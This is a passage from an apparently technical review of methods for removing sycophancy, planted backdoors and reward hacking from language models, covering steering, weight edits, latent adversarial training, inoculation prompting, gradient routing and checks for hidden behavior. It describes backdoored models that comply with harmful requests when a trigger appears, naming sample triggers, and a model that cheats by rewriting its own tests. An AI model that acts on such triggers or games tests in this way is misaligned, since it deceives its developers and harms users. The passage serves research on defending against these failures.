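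$$v^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}^+}h^{(l)}(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}^-}h^{(l)}(x),\qquad d^{(l)}=\frac{v^{(l)}}{\|v^{(l)}\|}$$

Here $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation on text $x$, $v$ is the steering vector, and $d$ is the same vector scaled to length 1.

Taking the difference cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so the sets should differ in little except the behavior. Yang and colleagues found their sycophancy direction from 450 pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, which was the letter of an answer that either agreed or disagreed with the user. Before using the direction to score training data, they checked that they could use it to make the models more or less sycophantic. Early steering methods used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), averaging over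 many pairs produces more robust vectors.

Persona vectors, introduced earlier as a way to score training data, are differences of this kind for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a developer can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait in the finished model, which could help when fine-tuning has accidentally introduced that trait.

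Steering methods commonly need contrasting examples, which *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes as an inherent limitation. A developer can easily produce examples of flattery, but if a backdoor's trigger is unknown, they have no triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones.

### Subtracting a direction and projecting it out

Steering subtracts a fixed amount of the vector from every activation at a chosen layer, while projection removes only as much of the direction as the activation contains:

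$$h'_{\text{steer}}=h-\alpha v,\qquad h'_{\text{project}}=h-d\,(d^\top h)$$

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, averaging $(4,3)$ on sycophantic responses and $(1,-1)$ on impartial ones. The vector $v$ is then $(3,4)$, its length is 5, and $d$ is $(0.6,0.8)$. With $\alpha=1$, the two methods change the averages as follows:

| Average activation | Strength along $d$ | After subtraction | New strength | After projection | New strength |
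|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| Sycophantic, (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |
| Impartial, (1, −1) | −0.2 | (−2, −5) | −5.2 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |

Subtraction turns the sycophantic average into the impartial one, but it also pushes the already impartial response far outside the normal range, which is one way steering can damage a model's ordinary answers. Projection barely changes the impartial response because there was little to remove. But it also prevents the model from using the direction legitimately, so the model might become worse at recognizing flattery in a letter it is editing.

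Both calculations happen while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the same weights without the extra code gets the original behavior back. This is acceptable for a company that serves a model from its own computers, and the company can adjust or withdraw the correction at any time, but the correction gives no protection once the weights are public.

A developer who wants a lasting change can fine-tune the model to stop using the direction, as Atil and colleagues did with toxicity, or build the projection into the weights.

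### Building the projection into the weights

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $z$ into an output $Wz$, which the model adds to its residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. Projecting $d$ out of that output gives

$$Wz-d\,(d^\top Wz)=(W-dd^\top W)\,z$$

The developer can therefore replace $W$ with $W-dd^\top W$ once, with no need to intervene again. Doing this for every matrix that writes to the residual stream keeps the direction out of the stream. Multiplying $dd^\top W$ by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the behavior instead of removing it, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it. Subtracting a fixed vector can't be built into $W$ this way, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on $z$.

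Glass and colleagues tested whether such edits survive further training. They suppressed refusals in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and separately strengthened a direction for brief answers. Developers usually want refusals, but they are easy to count. The researchers then trained all the weights of each edited model, using either SFT on a public instruction set or reinforcement learning with a reward model. The averages were:

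| Measure | Original | After edit | After edit and SFT | After edit and reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The SFT data was not chosen to restore refusals, and only about 0.1% of its examples contained one, but most of the refusals came back. SOLAR 10.7B returned to its original refusal rate, while Llama 3 8B recovered about half of its lost refusals.

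The edit was still in the weights. On average, training restored only 0.4% of the original strength along the edited direction, and never more than 2%. The models were now refusing in some other way. A developer who checked only that the edit was still there would wrongly conclude that the correction still worked.

Glass and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the recovered behavior no longer depends on the old direction. If they are right, repeating the edit would not help. They also didn't compare edited models with models fine-tuned to behave the same way, so their results don't show which kind of correction lasts longer.

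### Steering against sycophancy

When a prompt makes a model sycophantic, a few words in it are usually responsible. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) tried to find those words and use them to build a better steering vector. They asked each of 285 multiple-choice questions three times, with an invented expert endorsing a different wrong answer each time. They tested five models of about 8 billion parameters each on six arrangements of the prompt, some with two experts.

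To measure each token's contribution to the chosen answer, they used integrated gradients:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+s(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

Here $x$ is the numerical representation of the prompt, $x'$ is a neutral baseline, and $F$ is the logit of the model's answer. For each part of the input, the formula adds up how much that part raises $F$ as the input changes gradually from $x'$ to $x$.

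The text about the expert accounted for a larger share of the contribution when a model gave in than when it resisted. This was true in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. In four of the five models, giving in was associated with more weight on the assertion that an answer was correct, relative to the expert's credentials.

The researchers then built a steering vector for each arrangement:

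1. Take up to 50 prompts on which the model gave in, and find the five tokens that contributed most to each answer.
2. Replace those tokens with blanks and record how the activation at the end of the prompt changes.
3. Average the differences between the original and blanked activations.
4. Apply the average at one layer when the model answers, then rescale the activation to its original length.

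Sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations. The largest drop was in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, from 96.1% to 25.1% when two experts supported the wrong answer.

That final figure is suspicious because each question had four options, so a model that always answered "A" would also agree with the expert about 25% of the time. In their best configurations, four of the five models ended between 24.3% and 25.3%. The vector represents the influence of the misleading words, so one would expect the formula to subtract it, but the published formula adds it. Steering may have restored the models' judgment, or it may have disrupted their answers so badly that they agreed with the expert only by chance. We can't tell which from the sycophancy rate alone, so a test of steering should also report how many answers are correct. Some of the test prompts were also used to create the vectors, which makes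 the results look better than they would on new prompts.

### Latent adversarial training

Without triggered prompts, a developer can't calculate a backdoor's direction from averages. But if the developer has some idea of what the bad behavior is, an optimizer can search for a change to the activations that causes that behavior. Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs this search and then trains the model to behave well despite the change.

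Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version that targets a particular kind of response. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a good response $y$ and a bad response $\tilde y$. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the change and $g_\theta$ is the part after it, training alternates between two problems:

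$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

In the left-hand problem, the weights stay fixed and the goal is to find a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the bad response likely. In the right-hand problem, $\delta$ stays fixed and the weights are adjusted so that the model gives the good response anyway. In practice, $\delta$ changed the activations at four layers and only at the prompt tokens. If some $\delta$ has the same effect inside the model as the hidden trigger, the model learns to withstand the trigger even though it never appears in this training.

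They tested LAT on five models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors during reinforcement learning. Each model complied with harmful requests when a keyword appeared. The researchers used neither the keyword nor the models' own triggered responses, but they did train on other examples of harmful text. A separate reward model scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives the scores for four of the models:

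| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoors largely intact, and it strengthened the one in the fifth model. Adding LAT was far more effective and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that LAT solves the problem raised by the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

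That overstates the results. In the four models above, triggered responses still scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower than untriggered ones, so the triggers still had some effect. The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers knew that the planted behavior was harmful compliance. A developer who didn't know what a backdoor did would have to guess which bad responses to train against. LAT was also sensitive to the choice of data and layers and to the size of $\delta$.

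In other experiments, the researchers added LAT to methods for unlearning dangerous knowledge. With LAT, retraining on only two examples closed an average of 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 74.7% without it. LAT made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover but did not erase it.

Optimizing a change to the activations might also reveal a backdoor's trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors that produced a backdoor's behavior, then interpreted the vectors to work out which situation triggered it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

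### Disabling the parts that carry a backdoor

A developer who has the trigger can look for the components that respond to it. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, did this for attention heads:

1. Average each head's activation over prompts that contain the trigger.
2. On a prompt without the trigger, replace one head's activation with its triggered average. Measure how much more likely the planted response becomes.
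3. Rank the heads by this effect and set the activations of the highest-ranked ones to zero.

For head $j$ with triggered average $\bar a_j$, the effect on a clean prompt $x$ is

$$\text{CIE}_j=P(y'\mid x,\,a_j=\bar a_j)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

where $y'$ is the planted response and $|y'|$ is its length in tokens. The exponent stops long responses from looking less likely merely because they are long.

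The researchers also added up the triggered averages of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted at a single layer. The resulting attack success rates varied widely. The last column uses whichever layer worked best:

| Model | Planted behavior | Before (%) | 32 heads disabled (%) | Vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | Wrong news category | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
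| | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| | Harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong news category | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| | Harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues' later version of the paper, summarizes the result as a reduction of over 90% from disabling about 3% of the heads. Only two of these six cases showed a reduction that large.

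The results for the fixed refusal look even worse when the answers are judged for quality. The attack success rate counted only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that". Another researcher repeated the tests and had a language model judge the quality of each answer. Disabling 32 heads in Llama 2 reduced the exact sentence to 65% of answers, but about 99% were still refusals, many beginning "We are sorry". With the vector subtracted, at most 30.5% of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.6% for a model without the backdoor. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 20.7% and 73.8%. Disabling heads also made both models worse on ordinary prompts, and in Qwen2.5 the damage began with only two heads.

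These results seem to conflict with those of Li and Kim, who removed a backdoor by undoing poisoning's changes to MLP layers but not by undoing its changes to attention heads. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) suggests how both could be true. In its toy models, the backdoor relied mostly on MLP layers. It also needed attention heads, but it could use the clean model's heads. Disabling a head can therefore break a backdoor even when poisoning stored it elsewhere in the model.

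*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a whole set of neurons instead of ranking components individually. It gives each neuron a switch and trains the switches on 100 examples. With the chosen neurons off, the model should answer triggered prompts normally and other prompts as before. A penalty keeps the number of disabled neurons small.

To remove a refusal backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B, SafeSeek disabled 0.42% of the model's neurons. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero on the kind of prompt used to plant the backdoor and to 0.4% on others. The answers' word overlap with normal responses rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. The weakest result was for a backdoor triggered by a poetic style, which still worked 30.1% of the time on news from a different source.

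A low attack success rate can be misleading. When the researchers left out the technique that keeps each switch fully on or off during training, the rate fell to zero, but the method had broken the model, which also scored zero on a mathematics test.

SafeSeek requires the trigger, and a developer who has the trigger can fine-tune the model to ignore it. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the neurons they had located worked about as well as fine-tuning more of the model, so locating the backdoor saved computation but did not remove it more thoroughly. Finding triggers also remains difficult. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably elicit the backdoor behavior.

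### Detecting a backdoor and controlling it

A component can be active when a trigger is present, and only then, without causing the behavior that follows. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) showed this with Gaperon, the models that switch to French or German after a trigger learned in pretraining. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to look for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. They then tested the effect of removing those features.

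In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from attention, MLP layers and the residual stream could all identify triggered prompts perfectly, but removing the attention and MLP features rarely stopped the language switch. Removing residual-stream features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3% in one run, and the rate of German from 92% to zero in another. The starting rates were measured after the autoencoder had rebuilt the activations, which can weaken a backdoor by itself.

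The result also depended on the layer. By the final layer, the trigger's signal had largely become an ordinary signal to write French, and removing the selected features left the rate at 77%, slightly above the 71% before removal. An accurate probe therefore doesn't prove that subtracting its direction will change the behavior, so the developer has to test the edit.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had deleted the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. Removing features found by these autoencoders in a later layer reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. But the researchers chose the features using triggered prompts, which a real auditor could not do.

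Removing whole components can also remove useful abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads that process Gaperon's triggers with those that normally encode the output language. Of all the heads in the two groups combined, between 18% and 43% belonged to both, depending on the model. Disabling the trigger's heads could therefore harm the model's ordinary French. Editing smaller features within the residual stream may be more precise.

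### When one direction is enough

Removing a single direction works best when every route to the behavior passes through it. Gaperon's French backdoor nearly meets this condition. Early attention heads combine the trigger's words at its last token, the middle layers carry the signal forward, and the last MLP layer turns it into French. Changing a few features in the middle layers is enough to interrupt the signal. Removing a single direction also worked well on refusal, at least until Glass and colleagues trained the models again.

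Sycophancy is a harder target because agreement and flattery seem to have separate directions. The right direction can also vary by layer, as it did for toxicity. The developer then needs several vectors and a test for each form of the behavior.

If a backdoor is as redundant as the one Li and Kim studied, a small edit may seem to have no effect until the developer extends it to much more of the model.

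Even when one direction controls a behavior, later training can lead the model to produce it another way. When the developer controls how the model runs, Glass and colleagues therefore recommend steering it during use rather than editing it permanently, because the developer can recalculate the steering vector after each round of training.

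## Retraining so that unidentified data teaches less of the behavior

A developer who can afford to retrain the model may still not know which examples to leave out. Several methods keep the data and change what the model learns from it. Most require the developer to describe the behavior before training starts, but none requires a complete list of the bad examples.

### Asking for the behavior during training

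In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the trained model still answered other requests in English, though often in capitals.

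Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. This fits the factor of $1-p$ in the gradient of the usual loss. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, the example pushes the weights less toward Spanish.

The same group used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training to prevent emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the broad misbehavior caused by three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset (the one trained on insecure code still wrote it), so the instruction seems to protect only against the behavior it describes.

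For backdoors, the description can be quite vague. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger, with 6,000 examples of secure code. To every example they added an instruction telling the model that it was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token. After training, the trigger largely stopped causing misaligned answers under neutral system prompts, although the instruction identified neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. A developer would therefore have to suspect this kind of backdoor, and a trigger such as a subject or a writing style might need a different description.

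In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy by fine-tuning Gemma 2B on math problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the response praised the user and agreed. Ordinary training on this data taught the model to agree with wrong solutions too. Most instructions that told the model during training to assume the user was correct reduced this agreement with wrong solutions, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. Instructions to praise the user mostly didn't reduce the agreement, but they did reduce praise.

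The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the behavior. In four of five tests, this measure correlated with how well the instruction worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the measure didn't help because none of the instructions brought out the behavior.

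*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with emergent misalignment. Its inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the bad behavior, possibly because the original model refused. Some traits are hard to elicit with any prompt, so inoculation prompting is poorly suited to them.

A developer who can't identify the bad examples will also add the instruction to many good ones. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in their settings when they added it to entirely clean data, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

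### How inoculated behavior returns

An inoculated model may learn to misbehave when it sees a prompt resembling the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all to questions with the same unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of responses when asked its name with that instruction. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine almost never claimed to be Hitler without the system prompt, but those nine did so nearly 100% of the time when it was restored. The system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many responses.

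In another of their experiments, the inoculation prompt described the model as malicious, but the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" was still enough to elicit misaligned answers. An ordinary business could easily write such a prompt.

Training a model on its own responses reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers, the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training responses, and about 22% if another model had. When GPT-4.1 had written them, prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also helped but did not eliminate the problem.

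Some newer variants try to narrow the set of prompts that bring the behavior back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests stratified inoculation, which puts the instruction on only some examples. The unwanted trait appeared less than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons on prompts that didn't ask for it, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. The exact inoculation prompt could still bring the behavior back. In one test, it produced a score of 90.6 out of 100 for writing in capitals, compared with 14.0 for other requests for capitals.

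*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a learned label that ordinary typed text cannot reproduce. This worked well against cheating on programming tasks but failed on the sycophancy task with math problems, where models trained with the label agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with a typed prompt. Related words can also still trigger the unwanted behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where written prompts surrounded the label during training, a cue about quarantine raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51.

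### Adding the behavior's direction during training

Preventative steering replaces the instruction with the trait's persona vector. During training, the developer adds the vector to the activations at one layer:

$$\tilde h_\ell=h_\ell+\epsilon v$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $v$ is the vector and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. The developer adds the vector only during training. Ordinary steering does the opposite and subtracts the vector to suppress a trait.

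A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's activations have a strength of 1 along the "evil" direction, and a strength of 4 would best predict the evil responses in the training data. Ordinary training pushes the strength up toward 4. If the developer adds a vector of strength 5 in that direction during training, the total becomes 6, and training pushes it down instead. Once the developer removes the vector, the model is no more evil than before, and perhaps less.

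Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. Without a defense, training on evil responses pushed the activations along the evil direction. Preventative steering reversed the push, while inoculation prompting only reduced it to near zero. Steering still offered some protection when the researchers removed the part of the gradient that produced the reversal, so the reversal does not fully explain why steering works.

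They compared the two methods at strengths that interfered about equally with learning a harmless trait, writing in capitals. A judge scored the models' answers for evil from 0 to 100:

| Training data | No defense | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |

These settings also substantially weakened the wanted behavior, writing in capitals. When the evil responses were also in capitals, a model trained without either method wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% with inoculation and 50.8% with steering. Stronger settings prevented almost all of the evil behavior but also blocked the capitals. A developer who steers against flattery might similarly lose some of the politeness or helpfulness in the same responses.

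Preventative steering clearly outperforms inoculation when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues made a model intensely evil, then continued training it on the same kind of data. Steering left its score 61.0 points lower than undefended training did, while inoculation with a rotating set of three prompts left it only 0.7 points lower. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better on a moderately evil model, but still much less well than steering. This could matter for sycophancy, which Yang and colleagues found in models before preference training began. However, the evil models had only recently learned the trait through fine-tuning, and a habit acquired in pretraining may be harder to reduce.

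The vector has to represent the trait being prevented, since random vectors and a sycophancy vector gave almost no protection against evil. Most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so a developer who tests with only one system prompt could overestimate the protection.

### Confining the behavior to parameters that can be removed

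Gradient routing uses whatever labeled bad examples the developer has to control where the model stores what it learns. Selective Gradient Masking, a version from December 2025, reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted material and treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Text | Reserved parameters while the model reads | Parameters that training updates |
|---|---|---|
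| Labeled as unwanted | On | Reserved only |
| Labeled as acceptable | Off | All others |
| Unlabeled | On | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. REM also collects an image classifier's corruption in new neurons and then deletes them, but Selective Gradient Masking does the collecting during the original training run.

The method helps with unidentified examples because they tend to follow the labeled ones. Once the reserved parameters specialize in the unwanted material, similar text produces its largest relative updates there, even without a label. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left some of the Spanish unlabeled and calculated how much of it the remaining parameters had learned:

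$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007, and it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% unlabeled. A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 1. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest model in this comparison was still tiny.

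Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The masked model had less knowledge of biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain some biology. Its general knowledge was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained with 5% to 6% less computation. Its knowledge of related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained with 38% less.

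The removal was also fairly durable. Restoring the model's original performance on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. All of these results concern knowledge, which a developer can recognize by subject, whereas flattery can appear in a response on any subject.

### Gradient routing for dispositions

There is some evidence that gradient routing also works on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developer did not intend. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model also returned the code that tested its solution, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor detected one form of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passed.

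When the researchers penalized detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but removed one of the test's checks in about 26% of attempts. Their method, GRAFT, does not change the reward. It adds two sets of neurons to the model and lets detected cheating update only one of them, which the developer removes after training. All forms of cheating then fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When updates from detected cheating were not restricted this way, removing the same neurons left the model cheating in about 22% of attempts.

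This result provides little evidence about whether unlabeled cheating follows labeled cheating. The undetected forms hardly appeared during training with GRAFT because the model was already earning its reward through the detectable form.

In a supervised fine-tuning experiment closer to the problem of unidentified data, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents. Half of the records showed cheating, and the researchers labeled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, so the advantage was unclear. The researchers also trained only one model per method, and they chose which cheating records to label at random, whereas a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds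 of cheating repeatedly.

GRAFT can also remove useful skills that happened to develop in the discarded neurons. In later tests on cheating, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* found that on every model, GRAFT leaked less of the behavior than inoculation did. Routing therefore looks promising for reward hacking where a developer can label some of the cheating. Sycophancy may be harder to separate from the ordinary courtesy in the same responses.

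### Finding and changing what preference data teaches

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict what a preference dataset will teach a model before training on it. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the features in each response, group related features, and look for groups that are more active in the preferred responses. Across Olmo 3's preference data, these differences in activity predicted how Llama 3.1 8B changed after DPO with an $R^2$ of 0.9, though predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker, at 0.58. The search found examples that taught compliance with harmful requests and others that taught sycophancy about physics.

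Their way of changing the lesson starts from a standard result. If $p_{\text{before}}(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before preference training and the reward combines $n$ independent concepts, the ideal probability after training satisfies

$$p_{\text{after}}(y)\propto p_{\text{before}}(y)\,\big[c_1(y)\,c_2(y)\cdots c_n(y)\big]^{1/\beta}$$

Here $c_i$ measures how strongly response $y$ shows concept $i$, and $\beta$ limits how far training moves the model. To stop the data from teaching flattery, the developer needs to cancel the flattery term. Reward shaping does this by adding to DPO the kind of penalty used in reinforcement learning, with a probe or feature supplying the score. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering can be understood as making the concept likely in advance, so that training changes the model less to fit it.

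Bhalla and colleagues found that reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They couldn't get consistent improvements from inoculation prompting and left it out of that comparison. Steering the rejected responses worked better than steering the preferred ones, which worked poorly partly because training weakened the steering vector's effect.

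The best intervention reduced sycophancy about physics only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. On general tests, reward shaping returned sycophancy roughly to its level before DPO, which was already high. Stronger shaping reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. The preference data contained few clear examples of sycophancy, so the method had little to cancel. The formula also assumes that concepts are independent, but suppressing one kind of formatting, such as bold type, often reduced others.

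### Training the model to report its sources

DebugLM prepares for problems that the developer hasn't yet noticed. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each training dataset a tag and train on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary example. The other has a special marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}+\beta\mathcal L_{\text{tagged}}$$

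where $\beta$ sets the importance of learning the tags. When a developer later adds the marker, which works like a deliberate backdoor trigger, the model answers and then names a dataset.

On new prompts from five datasets, DebugLM models based on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%, so building the tags into the model may not be worth the trouble. DebugLM did better than the competing methods when answers were single letters, because those methods had almost nothing to compare.

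Mo and colleagues also trained the models to refuse questions associated with a chosen dataset. The models refused nearly all of those questions and almost none from the other datasets. This could quickly contain a problem with dangerous knowledge, but it would do little to fix sycophancy, because users still need an answer.

The accuracy figures show that the model can recognize which dataset a question and answer resemble, but not that removing the dataset would remove the behavior. The five datasets covered fairly distinct material, including medical conversations and invented authors. A habit such as flattery may instead come from many datasets at once, in which case a single tag could mislead the developer.

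### How much the developer must know beforehand

| Method | What the developer needs before training |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that brings out the behavior |
| Preventative steering | Contrasting examples and access to activations |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the bad examples, or a monitor that catches some |
| Reward shaping | Preference data and a score for the behavior |
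| DebugLM | A tag for each dataset, but no particular behavior in mind |

A developer who knows what is wrong with a model can use it to prepare much of the retraining for its replacement. If the model flatters users, for example, the developer can use it to test inoculation prompts, write contrasting examples and check a monitor. If the model has an undiscovered backdoor, the developer can't do this and must guess what to guard against. The feature analysis by Bhalla and colleagues may suggest behaviors to guard against in preference data, but only if they produce a noticeable difference between preferred and rejected responses.

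## Checking whether the behavior is gone or only hidden

A corrected model that passes the test it used to fail may have lost the unwanted behavior, or it may still show the behavior under other conditions. To find out which, a developer needs a comparison, ideally with a control, which is a similar model that never had the behavior. For a test model that was given the behavior through planted examples, the control is a copy trained the same way without them. For a real model, the developer may have to settle for an earlier checkpoint or a clean model of the same family and size.

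### A test procedure

The first three steps below need only prompts. In steps 4 and 5, the developer trains a copy of the corrected model and discards that copy afterward.

| Step | What to do | Result that suggests suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original conditions | Repeat the prompts that used to bring out the behavior, and compare the answers with normal ones | The old response is gone, but the answers are still worse than normal |
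| 2. Changed triggers | Paraphrase the trigger, shorten it, or move it within the prompt | A variant brings the behavior back |
| 3. New domains and agentic tasks | Test subjects, formats and tools that the corrective training did not cover | The behavior is absent from chat but appears in code or tool use |
| 4. Further benign training | Fine-tune briefly on ordinary data that doesn't show the behavior | The behavior returns in the corrected model but doesn't appear in the control |
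| 5. Retraining on the behavior | Fine-tune the corrected model and the control on the same few bad examples | The corrected model picks up the behavior sooner |
| 6. Capability and over-refusal | Test general ability, nearby good behaviors and harmless requests that look harmful | The behavior is absent only because the model answers badly or refuses |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. If a model fails step 2 or 3, ordinary users could run into the behavior. If it fails only step 5, traces of the behavior remain, but someone would have to fine-tune the model to exploit them. A company that keeps the weights private might accept that risk, but a developer who publishes them probably shouldn't.

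When the trigger is unknown, the developer can't test it directly in steps 1 and 2, but the remaining steps still help. The developer can also run the whole procedure on test models with known backdoors to see whether the correction method usually works.

### Why attack success rate misleads

Researchers usually score step 1 by attack success rate, which often counts only the exact planted response. Suppose a backdoored model answers every triggered prompt with one fixed refusal. Without the backdoor, it would give good answers to 70 of 100 test prompts. After a correction, its answers to the same prompts with the trigger are as follows:

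| Answer to the triggered prompt | Number |
|---|---:|
| The exact planted refusal | 5 |
| A refusal in other words | 45 |
| A wrong or garbled answer | 20 |
| A good answer | 30 |

The attack success rate has fallen from 100% to 5%, so the correction looks 95% effective. But a user who includes the trigger still gets a good answer less than half as often as they should. In 2026, the researcher who retested Yu and colleagues' edits to attention heads proposed a measure that takes this into account:

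$$\text{behavioral attack success rate}=1-\frac{g_{\text{triggered}}}{g_{\text{expected}}}$$

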